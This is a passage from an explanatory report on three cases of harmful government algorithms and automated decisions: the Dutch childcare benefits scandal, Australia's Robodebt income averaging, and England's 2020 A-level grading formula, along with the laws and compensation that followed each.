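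Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

When the model selected a family, the authority suspended the family's payments and an official opened the file. The official could not see why the score was high. Parents had to send more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, but when they asked what was missing or wrong, the authority often did not answer. The official could label them fraudsters for any error, however small. The authority also had a financial reason to be severe, because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs.

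The authority could reclaim the whole benefit if the childcare contract lacked a signature, or if the parents paid their own share late or incompletely. Because poorer families were reimbursed at a higher rate, they had to repay more for the same mistake. Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €20,000 a year, and each pays its provider €100 too little. The poorer family, reimbursed at 96%, would have to repay €19,200, while the richer family, reimbursed at 33.3%, would have to repay €6,660.

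Another rule would then apply to both families. If the authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000 in total, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, it automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without anyone checking whether this was true. Parents with this second label could not repay in instalments, so the authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans quickly.

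For two decades the tax authority also kept secret blacklists of people it suspected of fraud, sometimes without good evidence, and shared information from them with other public bodies. People could not find out why they were listed. Being blacklisted raised a person's risk score for childcare benefit, so an unproven suspicion could lead to a new investigation. Aleid Wolfsen, head of the Dutch data protection authority, said that some people had been refused payment arrangements or debt restructuring as a result. His agency fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for how it handled data on applicants' nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over the blacklists.

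### Chermaine Leysner's bill

In 2012 Chermaine Leysner received a letter demanding that she repay the childcare benefits she had received since 2008, more than €100,000 in total. She was studying social work and had three children under six. She told Heikkilä that she had assumed it was a big mistake. The dispute lasted nine years. Her son sometimes went to school with a hole in his shoe. She suffered depression and burnout while her mother had cancer, and she separated from her children's father.

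Heikkilä tells this story to introduce an article about the risks of algorithms. But the risk model began operating in 2013, a year after the letter, so it cannot have selected Leysner. Heikkilä writes that it is unclear why she was selected, and suggests that it may have been because her twins entitled her to more support. Leysner was born in the Netherlands and has Surinamese roots, so prejudice is another possibility. She is certainly a victim of the tax authority, but it is uncertain whether an automated system harmed her, as the term "named victim" requires here.

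More than 68,000 people have come forward as victims, and the state has compensated 44,000, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. A Czech member of the European Parliament told colleagues that 555 of them had not returned by the end of 2021. These figures do not show how many of the children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

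### What the software did and what the rules did

Each step of a family's ordeal had a different cause, and so would need a different remedy.

| What happened to the family | Cause | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The authority picked it for investigation | The risk score, or officials' own searches | Test the model for bias and remove nationality |
| Its payments stopped | The authority's practice after selection | Keep paying until the check is finished |
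| It had to repay everything | The law, as officials and courts read it | Reclaim only what the error was worth |
| It could not pay in instalments | The €3,000 rule | Judge each family's case |
| It could not defend itself | Officials' silence and a model they could not see into | Give parents reasons and the evidence |

A family's expected harm was roughly its chance of being investigated multiplied by what it would lose if the investigation went badly. The model affected the chance, and the repayment rules determined most of the loss. If a perfectly fair model had selected the same number of families, the total damage might have been about the same, though immigrants would have borne less of it. With the same model but proportionate repayment, a wrongly flagged family might have faced some worrying weeks without benefits and a small bill, but the authority would still have been discriminating.

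Amnesty calls the model "a small but important" part of the scandal. It matters partly because officials may trust a score more than a colleague's hunch. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, said in a debate there in October 2022 that officials had followed the computers blindly. She also said the algorithm had done exactly what it was built to do, after the government told the tax authority to fight fraud harshly and efficiently.

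The repayment rule involved no machine learning. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted that the law required parents to repay everything, and reversed that position only in October 2019. The €3,000 rule was a single threshold that anyone could apply by hand. Simple arithmetic can cause harm on a large scale, as it also did in Australia's Robodebt scheme, and a law on artificial intelligence may not cover it.

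### How the affair came out

Two childcare businesses were among the first to notice the problem. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet, according to the tax publisher Nextens. A nursery in Almere complained after the tax authority stopped the benefits of half its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin. A nursery could see this pattern across families, whereas a single parent's loss of benefits might have been the result of a mistake. In April 2017 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip about dual nationality that led to its investigation, according to its fine decision. That August the National Ombudsman published a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

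Four government advisory bodies had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The warnings concerned statistical victims rather than identifiable individuals, and ministers did little in response. The scandal reached the wider public in 2018. Reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept pursuing it, as did the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. On 17 December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, although Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next one.

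In February 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry published a 500-page report that criticised much more than software. It described those responsible as "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", in Dutch News's translation.

### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused. Parents who lost more can claim back what the authority wrongly reclaimed, plus 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for each half-year that their problems lasted, according to a progress report to the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025). By this formula, a parent who wrongly repaid €100,000 and whose problems lasted nine years would get €34,000 on top of the refund. By October 2025, 97% of the parents who had applied had received the result of a full assessment.

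The flat payment was a simple response to public anger at years of delay and disbelief. It also seems to have gone to many people who had not been wronged in the way the scheme assumed. According to NL Times, the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not really victims. At €30,000 each, that would come to at least €600 million. The government had classed these parents as victims because the tax authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without a letter, giving them no chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that, according to records, many of them had been sent letters. NRC's sources said the ministers responsible for the scheme blocked the use of those records because they feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

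NRC based its report on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. The government's auditors had confirmed earlier in 2026 that the letter records were accurate. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. It said it had decided at the start to believe parents who told it they had received no letter.

The flat scheme also harmed the worst-hit families. In a June 2024 debate in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, Omtzigt called it the original mistake because it had put people who were still in serious trouble into a huge queue and in effect sent them to the back. The victims' stories had created the political will to pay, but they also made it hard for a minister to ask who had a valid claim.

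### A register without a legal duty

Parents and journalists could not find out that the risk model existed, let alone how it worked. The government's algorithm register, a public website that opened in 2022, addresses that problem. The register came partly from a motion by the member of parliament Jesse Klaver. That motion is filed with parliament's papers on the benefits inquiry, which shows the scandal's influence on the register.

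Campaigners counted a compulsory register among their victories after the government said it would soon require one, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*. A large majority of the lower house later voted for a motion demanding compulsory registration of new high-risk algorithms in central government, the IT magazine Computable reported. But in September 2025 the junior interior minister, E. van Marum, wrote in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025) that a legal duty was not appropriate for the time being. His letter relies instead on the ministries' promise to list their high-risk AI systems by the end of that year, and Van Marum also wanted standards that an independent auditor could check.

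Registration is government policy, but Dutch law did not require it when Van Marum wrote. The register still grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Van Marum did not estimate how many algorithms were missing, and asked the government's auditors to check how complete the entries were.

The data protection authority has had a unit for algorithms since 2023. It coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI that put fundamental rights at risk, in both business and government. Fraud profiling continues. In May 2026 a commission warned that the practice could discriminate and called for a halt, NL Times reported.

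### Did the scandal shape the EU AI Act?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and some companies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong. High-risk systems include those that help authorities decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, so the requirement would cover a model like the tax authority's.

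The timing is consistent with the scandal having influenced this duty, and one negotiator cited the scandal when arguing for it. The European Commission's proposal for the act, published in April 2021, three months after the Dutch cabinet fell, did not include such an assessment. Van Sparrentak, who negotiated on the act for the Greens, was already pushing for one in March 2022, when she told Heikkilä that the proposal would not protect people from a similar scandal. In the October 2022 debate, she called for a compulsory human rights test and said she wanted the act to ensure that nothing like the benefits affair could happen again.

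The Netherlands also had a model the EU could copy, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for public bodies that researchers had developed at the interior ministry's request. In April 2022 the lower house voted to make such assessments compulsory for algorithms used to judge people. *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*, from the civil liberties group ECNL, presented the vote as a way to prevent another benefits scandal and urged the EU to follow. During the negotiations, Van Sparrentak invited two of the researchers to explain the questionnaire at the European Parliament, according to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament*.

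Other people wanted the duty for other reasons. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it "a crucial point that is missing" in June 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*, which reports the remark, says several political groups agreed and does not mention the Netherlands. In a joint statement published by AlgorithmWatch (2024), campaign groups took credit for convincing the EU institutions. EU law had also required similar assessments for risky uses of personal data since 2018. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was already in the policy stream, and the scandal gave its supporters a powerful example. The scandal probably made Article 27 more likely to pass, but the evidence does not show that it was necessary.

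The same campaigners doubted that the duty would achieve much, partly because the act does not oblige a public body to prevent the harms it identifies. The Dutch case supports their doubt, since four advisory bodies identified the danger of debt years before the government acted. Many people who work with high-risk AI also do not know how to assess its effects on rights, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025), which interviewed developers, users and experts.

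The duty was due to apply from August 2026. That July, the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed Article 27 and most other duties concerning high-risk uses such as benefits and policing until 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices has until August 2028, and the act's rules for the largest models are not affected. According to the regulation, late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance harder than expected. The regulation also lets public bodies reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and they are to receive a standard questionnaire.

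A public authority that is already using a high-risk system when the rules begin to apply has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design. A benefits agency could therefore keep using an existing risk model without a rights assessment until more than nine years after the Dutch cabinet resigned.

### SyRI and "Super-SyRI"

A Dutch court had acted against another fraud-detection system, SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI let public bodies combine their records on residents and used software to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A coalition of civil society groups challenged the law behind it. Their case did not depend on showing that the software had falsely accused anyone, so they did not need an example like Leysner's family.

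On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people scored could check how it worked, and the court found the safeguards too weak to justify the intrusion. Dutch law allows organisations to sue in the public interest. In a US federal court, people whom SyRI had scored but not harmed might have lacked standing to sue, like the 6,332 people in the TransUnion case whose false terrorist alerts no lender had seen.

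The ruling ended SyRI, but it did not settle how far the state may go in pooling data. The government was already preparing the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, which critics nicknamed "Super-SyRI". According to a speaker in the Eerste Kamer, the lower house passed it on 17 December 2020. The parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* the same day.

The senate took another three and a half years, and opponents cited the benefits scandal throughout. In May 2024 the SyRI-coalitie (2024) warned senators that partnerships could share suspicions and whole blacklists as well as facts, and said the scandal had shown the consequences of such sharing. Computable reported that a union and a council representing benefit claimants feared new scandals, and that the data protection authority had opposed several drafts. According to the Tweede Kamer record, Jesse Six Dijkstra of Omtzigt's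 party said in the lower house that there was a very real risk of repeating the same mistakes.

The senate approved the law on 18 June 2024, and it took effect on 1 March 2025. It is narrower than its nickname suggests. It covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets, and complex problems such as domestic violence, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Senate approves Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The government argues that these bodies were already sharing information and that the law gives them clear rules and safeguards. Computable reports that people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data. Tax officials had given parents much less, though a notice helps only if it gives people enough information to challenge a suspicion.

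## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Like the Dutch rule that made parents repay everything, Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people through simple arithmetic. The government guessed what people earned each fortnight by dividing a yearly total into equal parts. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it unlawfully claimed that about 433,000 people owed at least A$1.763 billion in overpaid benefits. It collected about A$751 million, as Justice Beach recounted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Legal advice, tribunal decisions and reports of suicides did not stop the scheme. The government abandoned the method two weeks before a court was due to hear a former student's case against it.

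### How averaging creates a debt

Benefits for Australian students and jobseekers depend on what they earn each fortnight. They declare these earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits. Employers report yearly totals to the tax office, and Robodebt compared the two sets of figures.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims unemployment benefit from January to June. She correctly tells Centrelink that she is earning nothing. Her employer's tax record lists the whole tax year, July to June, as her period of employment. Centrelink spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she was out of work. If the record showed that she left in December, averaging would spread her earnings over only the 13 fortnights she worked.

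In 2017 a single person on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, could earn A$104 a fortnight before the benefit was reduced. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. Earnings of A$1,000 in a fortnight would therefore have cut that fortnight's benefit by A$522.60, almost all of it. Centrelink would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$6,793.80 over 13 fortnights, although it had paid her the right amount.

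Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but people on these benefits often have casual or unstable jobs. Peter Whiteford, an expert adviser to the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it also suits students badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student can easily work full-time for half of a tax year and study for the other half.

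### Automation and the burden of proof

Centrelink had used tax records since 2001 to find people who might have declared too little income. If people did not reply to its letters, officials asked their employers or banks for the fortnightly figures. Centrelink raised about 20,000 potential debts a year this way (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020, *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*). Robodebt dropped those enquiries and could raise 20,000 a week.

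An algorithm is any fixed procedure for turning information into a result, so dividing a salary by 26 counts as one. Centrelink's algorithm did so much damage because the agency applied it to hundreds of thousands of people without first checking whether it suited them. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023 and concluded that "removing the human element" had been a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Anyone who saw Centrelink's calculation could follow it, but the Commission warned that more sophisticated AI could do worse because people would find it harder to work out what had gone wrong.

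Putting officials back into the process did not fix the scheme. By 2018 a compliance officer reviewed each case before raising a debt, but had to follow a manual. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes its rules. If two attempts to telephone the person failed, the officer was to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough. The officer could not use the earnings the person had declared at the time unless they had spoken and verified those earnings together.

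Centrelink expected people to disprove their debts, often with payslips or bank statements from years earlier, although a creditor normally has to show that it is owed money. Under the old procedure, the woman in the example would have owed nothing even if she had ignored every letter, because her employer would have told Centrelink that she earned nothing after December. Under Robodebt, if she did not reply, Centrelink treated its guess as a debt. In the scheme's first version, it also added a 10% penalty to about 72% of debts, often because people had not responded. Browne and Brumby-Rendell report that only 1.1% of debts received a formal internal review, and many of the reviewers used averaging again.

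### Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato

In June 2018 Centrelink told Madeleine Masterton that she owed A$3,725.04, plus a penalty, for a period several years earlier when she had been studying and working part-time. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, sued on her behalf in February 2019. Within a week Centrelink had cut the debt to A$602.87. It then recalculated without averaging, accepted the income she had originally declared, and found that she owed nothing.

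The government's lawyers now argued that without a debt the court had nothing to decide. If that argument had succeeded, the government could have protected the scheme by cancelling the debt of anyone who sued while still using averaging on everyone else. The court never ruled on the argument, because in June 2019 Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato.

Amato worked at a café throughout the 2011–12 tax year. She switched from full-time to casual work when she began studying in February 2012, and soon afterwards claimed a student benefit. Centrelink averaged her earnings of A$24,811 over the whole year, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight, almost four times what she had earned in the fortnights when it paid her the benefit. It sent eight letters to an address she had left in 2014, although the post office had returned one of the first. In February 2018 an officer left her two phone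 messages on consecutive days. Less than an hour after the second, the officer applied the average and concluded she owed A$2,924.28. Centrelink added a penalty of A$291.10.

That September the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned about the debt from her accountant four months later. About a month after she sued, the department demanded records from her employer and bank, which it could have done before it billed her. It received them within two weeks, and they showed that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others.

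Amato's lawyers filed their arguments on 11 November 2019. Eight days later the press reported that Centrelink would stop raising debts from income averages alone. The government confirmed that it had changed the policy after receiving legal advice about the lawsuits, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). On 25 November the government conceded that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had all been unlawful. The court issued orders that both sides had agreed to. The decision that she owed money was irrational because the officer had no evidence that she earned the same amount every fortnight, and her declared income was evidence that she did not.

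The concession concerned one person's debt, but in 2020 the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. The two lawsuits are the most likely immediate cause of the scheme's end, though the government also faced pressure from Senate inquiry hearings and a class action that the law firm Gordon Legal was preparing. Masterton and Amato were named victims, but there is little sign that public sympathy for them decided the matter. They had free lawyers and a hearing date in a court that could declare the method unlawful. The average Robodebt was about A$4,000, a ruinous sum for someone on benefits but far too little to justify paying for a Federal Court case.

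### Why earlier warnings failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. But by 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. The government expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

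The Royal Commission found that Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. The BBC's *Robodebt* reported that he rejected the findings against him and said he had "acted in good faith and on clear and deliberate department advice".

People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won, and in many cases the tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. A win cancelled that person's debt but did not require the department to change its method for anyone else. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing the tribunal's important first-level decisions on social security and bringing them to senior officials' attention. Without such a system, a department could lose the same argument repeatedly, and the next person to dispute a debt would not find out.

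The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme. Browne and Brumby-Rendell say that this and other scrutiny led to some "tweaks", but Centrelink kept averaging. The Royal Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had shaped one of the Ombudsman's reports. It recommended that officials be legally required to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the Commission's head, Catherine Holmes, also found that the tribunal, the information commissioner's office and the office that coordinates government legal services had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

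Many of these warnings came from individual disputes and set out exactly what was wrong, so they were not too statistical to understand. They failed mainly because officials and ministers who wanted the savings still had the decision, whereas Amato's lawyers were about to put it to a judge.

### The deaths

The Royal Commission heard evidence from the mothers of two men who died by suicide after Centrelink pursued them for debts: Rhys Cauzzo, 28, and Jarrad Madgwick, 22. The news site Riotact reported that Madgwick was applying for unemployment benefit in 2019 when he was told he owed just under A$2,000. The inquiry also knew of a third death, which appeared to have resulted from a letter sent in 2017. It was confident that there had been others, but nobody knows how many. Suicide seldom has a single cause, but the inquiry concluded that the scheme had caused despair that led people to take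 their own lives.

By July 2017 Alan Tudge, then the minister responsible for Centrelink, knew of at least two suicides that the families blamed partly on the scheme. He did not order a comprehensive review. He wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled her son's case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The inquiry found the letter misleading, according to AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*. Centrelink continued to use averaging for more than two years.

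Even a death that a family had connected to the scheme did not lead the government to change it. The government also made it risky to complain in public, because a minister might respond to a person's story about a false debt by giving the media details from their file. The Royal Commission found that Tudge had used information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from criticism, and called this an abuse of power.

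### The class action

Gordon Legal filed its class action on 19 November 2019, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the settlement. They argued from the new evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

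The government settled again, and Justice Beach approved the new terms on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original sum. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the appeal, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. Most can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove larger losses. Compensation for a recognised psychiatric illness is capped at A$50,000.

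The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. The first settlement gave them nothing. The new one still excludes people who answered Centrelink's letters with their real earnings and whose debts Centrelink calculated from those figures. Some objected that they had suffered the same anguish, but Beach considered the exclusion fair because Centrelink had not raised unlawful debts against them.

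### The law on automated decisions since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 56 numbered recommendations, two of them specifically about automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automation across its services. Under this framework, agencies would have to explain in plain language how they use automated decisions, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit these systems for technical problems, bias and unfairness.

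In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* made clear that it had agreed only to consider creating a framework and an auditor. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and in July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). By late November, Parliament had still not passed a law on automated decision-making.

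Some changes reach beyond welfare debts. In 2024 Parliament replaced the tribunal and, as the Royal Commission had recommended, restored the Administrative Review Council, which advises on government decision-making. In the same year it amended the Privacy Act so that, from December 2026, agencies and many companies must disclose in their privacy policies when they use computers to make decisions that significantly affect people. That amendment came out of a wider review of privacy law, so Robodebt was at most one reason for it.

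Officials who want a bill that lets a computer make administrative decisions must now consult the Attorney-General's Department first, and the legislation must expressly authorise such decisions, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). Senate committees check whether the bill would let software make decisions that call for judgement about an individual case. These checks apply to any area of government, but they are of little use if a department claims that it needs no new legislation, as Robodebt's designers did. Another of the accepted recommendations addresses that problem more directly by requiring ministers' budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether the proposal needs a change in the law.

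On 7 September 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations on automated decisions. It would require risk assessments, explanations and human accountability for decisions including those on aged care, disability support and unemployment benefits. Three days later the government introduced a bill to stop Robodebt compensation from reducing people's benefits. That bill became law on 18 September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), while Chaney's was still before Parliament in late November. A narrow bill for people already owed compensation is much easier to pass than rules for every federal agency.

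Averaging was already unlawful under the Social Security Act, so the lack of a specific law on automation did not cause Robodebt. Another legal prohibition might have made little difference to a department that was already disregarding legal advice. An outside auditor, or a duty to publish the calculation, would have had a better chance of exposing the scheme early, if the auditor could force the department to respond.

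In its formal response, the Australian Government blamed ministers of the previous government and the institutions that should have stopped the scheme. It said it had provided resources to carry out the reforms and had gone further than some recommendations required. In September 2026, a spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Kate Chaney's website. Taking care is reasonable because one law would have to suit agencies that make very different decisions, but this is a weaker explanation for having no law more than three years after the Royal Commission reported.

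Meanwhile, the government has continued to automate decisions. In June 2026 a former Human Rights Commissioner, Edward Santow, and his colleague Sarah Sacher criticised a bill on the national disability insurance scheme for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards. They wanted it to state more clearly which decisions were safe to automate (Santow and Sacher, 2026). Parliament passed the bill in August (Weisenberger, 2026). In October the employment department confirmed it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for jobseekers, which it had begun suspending more than two years earlier because of computer errors and failures to follow social security policy. The department promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates said it had not shown how it had corrected the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026).

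## England's 2020 exam grades

In August 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used a formula to set A-level grades after the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Students usually take A-levels at 18, and universities offer them places conditional on their grades. The formula lowered 39.1% of the grades that teachers had proposed. After protests and two threats of legal action, the government dropped the formula four days after results day and used the teachers' grades instead. Parliament passed no law in response, and the remedy probably harmed other students who never found out.

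### Why Ofqual adjusted teachers' grades

Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject and to rank the students. It explained in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) that people are better at judging who is stronger than at predicting how well each will do.

The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-stars, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Ofqual had never seen such a rise in a single year. Teachers could have produced it honestly. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of an A. A teacher who considers them one at a time can reasonably give all ten an A, but about four would miss it in a real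 exam.

Ofqual said its main purpose was fairness between students in the same year. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a student with a generous teacher could have got a better grade than an equally good student with a strict one. Lenon (2020) gave a similar defence in *A-level Results 2020*, arguing that "very optimistic schools" would otherwise have done unfairly well. Ofqual also wanted universities and employers to be able to trust that a 2020 grade meant the same as an earlier one.

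Exam boards use national statistics in ordinary years too, to decide how many marks each grade requires, but each student's own answers determine which grade they get. In 2020 there were no answers to mark, so Ofqual relied on the past results of the student's school.

### How the formula set a grade

For each subject, the formula started with the share of the school's recent students who had got each grade or better. It then compared this year's class with earlier ones by their results in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. National figures showed what A-level grades students with similar GCSE results usually got. A class with better GCSE results than its predecessors therefore got a higher prediction:

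Predicted share = past share + r × (expected share for this year's class − expected share for earlier classes)

Here r is the proportion of students whose GCSE results the exam boards could find, either in this year's class or in the earlier ones, whichever proportion was lower. The boards then assigned the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Ofqual illustrated this with a class of 35. Of the school's earlier students, 6.7% had got an A-star. This year's class had slightly better GCSE results, so the prediction rose to 7.9%, or about 2.8 students. The top three students in the ranking therefore got an A-star and the next five got an A. The formula also predicted that 96.9% of the class, or about 34 students, would pass, so the student ranked last failed. The calculation did not use the grades their teachers had proposed.

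Suppose no student at a school has got better than a B in a subject for three years. This year's class has 25 students, and the teachers propose an A-star for the best student. If the class as a whole has the same GCSE profile as earlier classes, the predicted share of A grades is zero, so that student gets a B.

Her own GCSE results could help her, but only by raising the class average. Suppose her results are in the top tenth nationally, while those of all her classmates and the earlier students are in the fifth tenth from the top. In Ofqual's illustrative figures, 78.6% of students in the top tenth got an A or better, compared with 6.7% in the fifth. She therefore raises the expected number of students with at least an A by 0.72, which rounds up to one, so she gets an A. She raises the expected number of A-stars by only 0.36, which rounds down to none. A final national adjustment could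 still move students near a boundary up or down a grade.

Ofqual tested the formula on 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result. But a student can lose a university place over one grade, and the test assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly. Ofqual also found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any demographic group. A formula can pass both tests and still regularly give too low a grade to students who are much better than past students at their school.

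### Why small classes did better

Past percentages are a poor guide to the grades of a very small class, so Ofqual let groups of five or fewer keep their teachers' grades, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm*. For larger groups of up to 15, it blended the teachers' grades with the formula's, and above 15 it used the formula alone. It measured a group's size as the harmonic mean of the number of students in 2020 and the number in earlier years. A class of eight with 24 students in earlier years counted as 12, so its teachers' grades had a weight of 30%. Nearly a fifth of A-level entries in 2019 came from groups of 15 or fewer.

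Because teachers tended to be generous, students in small classes were likely to gain. Ofqual expected this and considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep national results steady. It decided against that because students in large classes would then have got lower grades than the formula predicted for them. Instead, it let national results rise, so those students were worse off only relative to students in small classes.

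At private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points to 48.6%, compared with a rise of 2 points at comprehensive schools (Carr, 2020, *A-level results 2020*). At sixth-form colleges, which often teach large groups, the share rose by only 0.3 points (Goodier, 2020, *Top A-level grades soar at private schools*). Class size does not explain the whole gap. Even after the government scrapped the formula, the share of A-stars rose almost twice as much at private schools as in the state sector (Tes, *Private schools open gap despite U-turn*).

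### Four days in August

Students got their results on 13 August. The formula had lowered 35.6% of teachers' grades by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and had raised just over 2%, according to Research Professional News (2020). Scotland's government had retreated from a similar system earlier that week.

Curtis Parfitt-Ford, the best-known opponent of the formula, was an 18-year-old at a comprehensive school in west London who had received the grades he was predicted. He told the Press Association, in an interview published by The Canary, that he could not stand by while his friends got grades they did not deserve. More than 135,000 people signed his petition, according to FE Week's *Legal action threat over A-level results fiasco*. The campaign group Foxglove supported him, and its director Cori Crider said the system "treats pupils as statistics, not individuals", in a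 statement reproduced in Statewatch's *Legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers' exams*.

His lawyers sent the government a formal warning of legal action on 14 August. They argued, among other things, that Ofqual had breached its equality duties and had not consulted the public on the particular formula. The Good Law Project, which brings cases in the public interest, prepared a second challenge with six students who are more accurately called named victims. Dickens profiled them in *From all Bs to Es*. Their case concerned the lack of a proper way to appeal, according to Monckton Chambers' *New term and summer round-up* (2020). The equality commission also warned that it might intervene.

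On 17 August the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that students would get their teachers' grades. Students whom the formula had graded higher kept the higher grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The legal letters added to the pressure but are unlikely to have been decisive on their own. Robodebt sent people their debts one at a time over several years, so each could suppose that the mistake was theirs alone. Ofqual's formula disappointed a large share of a year group on the same morning, with university places at stake, and ministers could satisfy almost all of them at once by using the teachers' grades, which had already been collected.

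### Who paid for the higher grades

The remedy brought back the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. According to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020), 37.7% of the teachers' grades were A or above, compared with 27.6% after the formula was applied.

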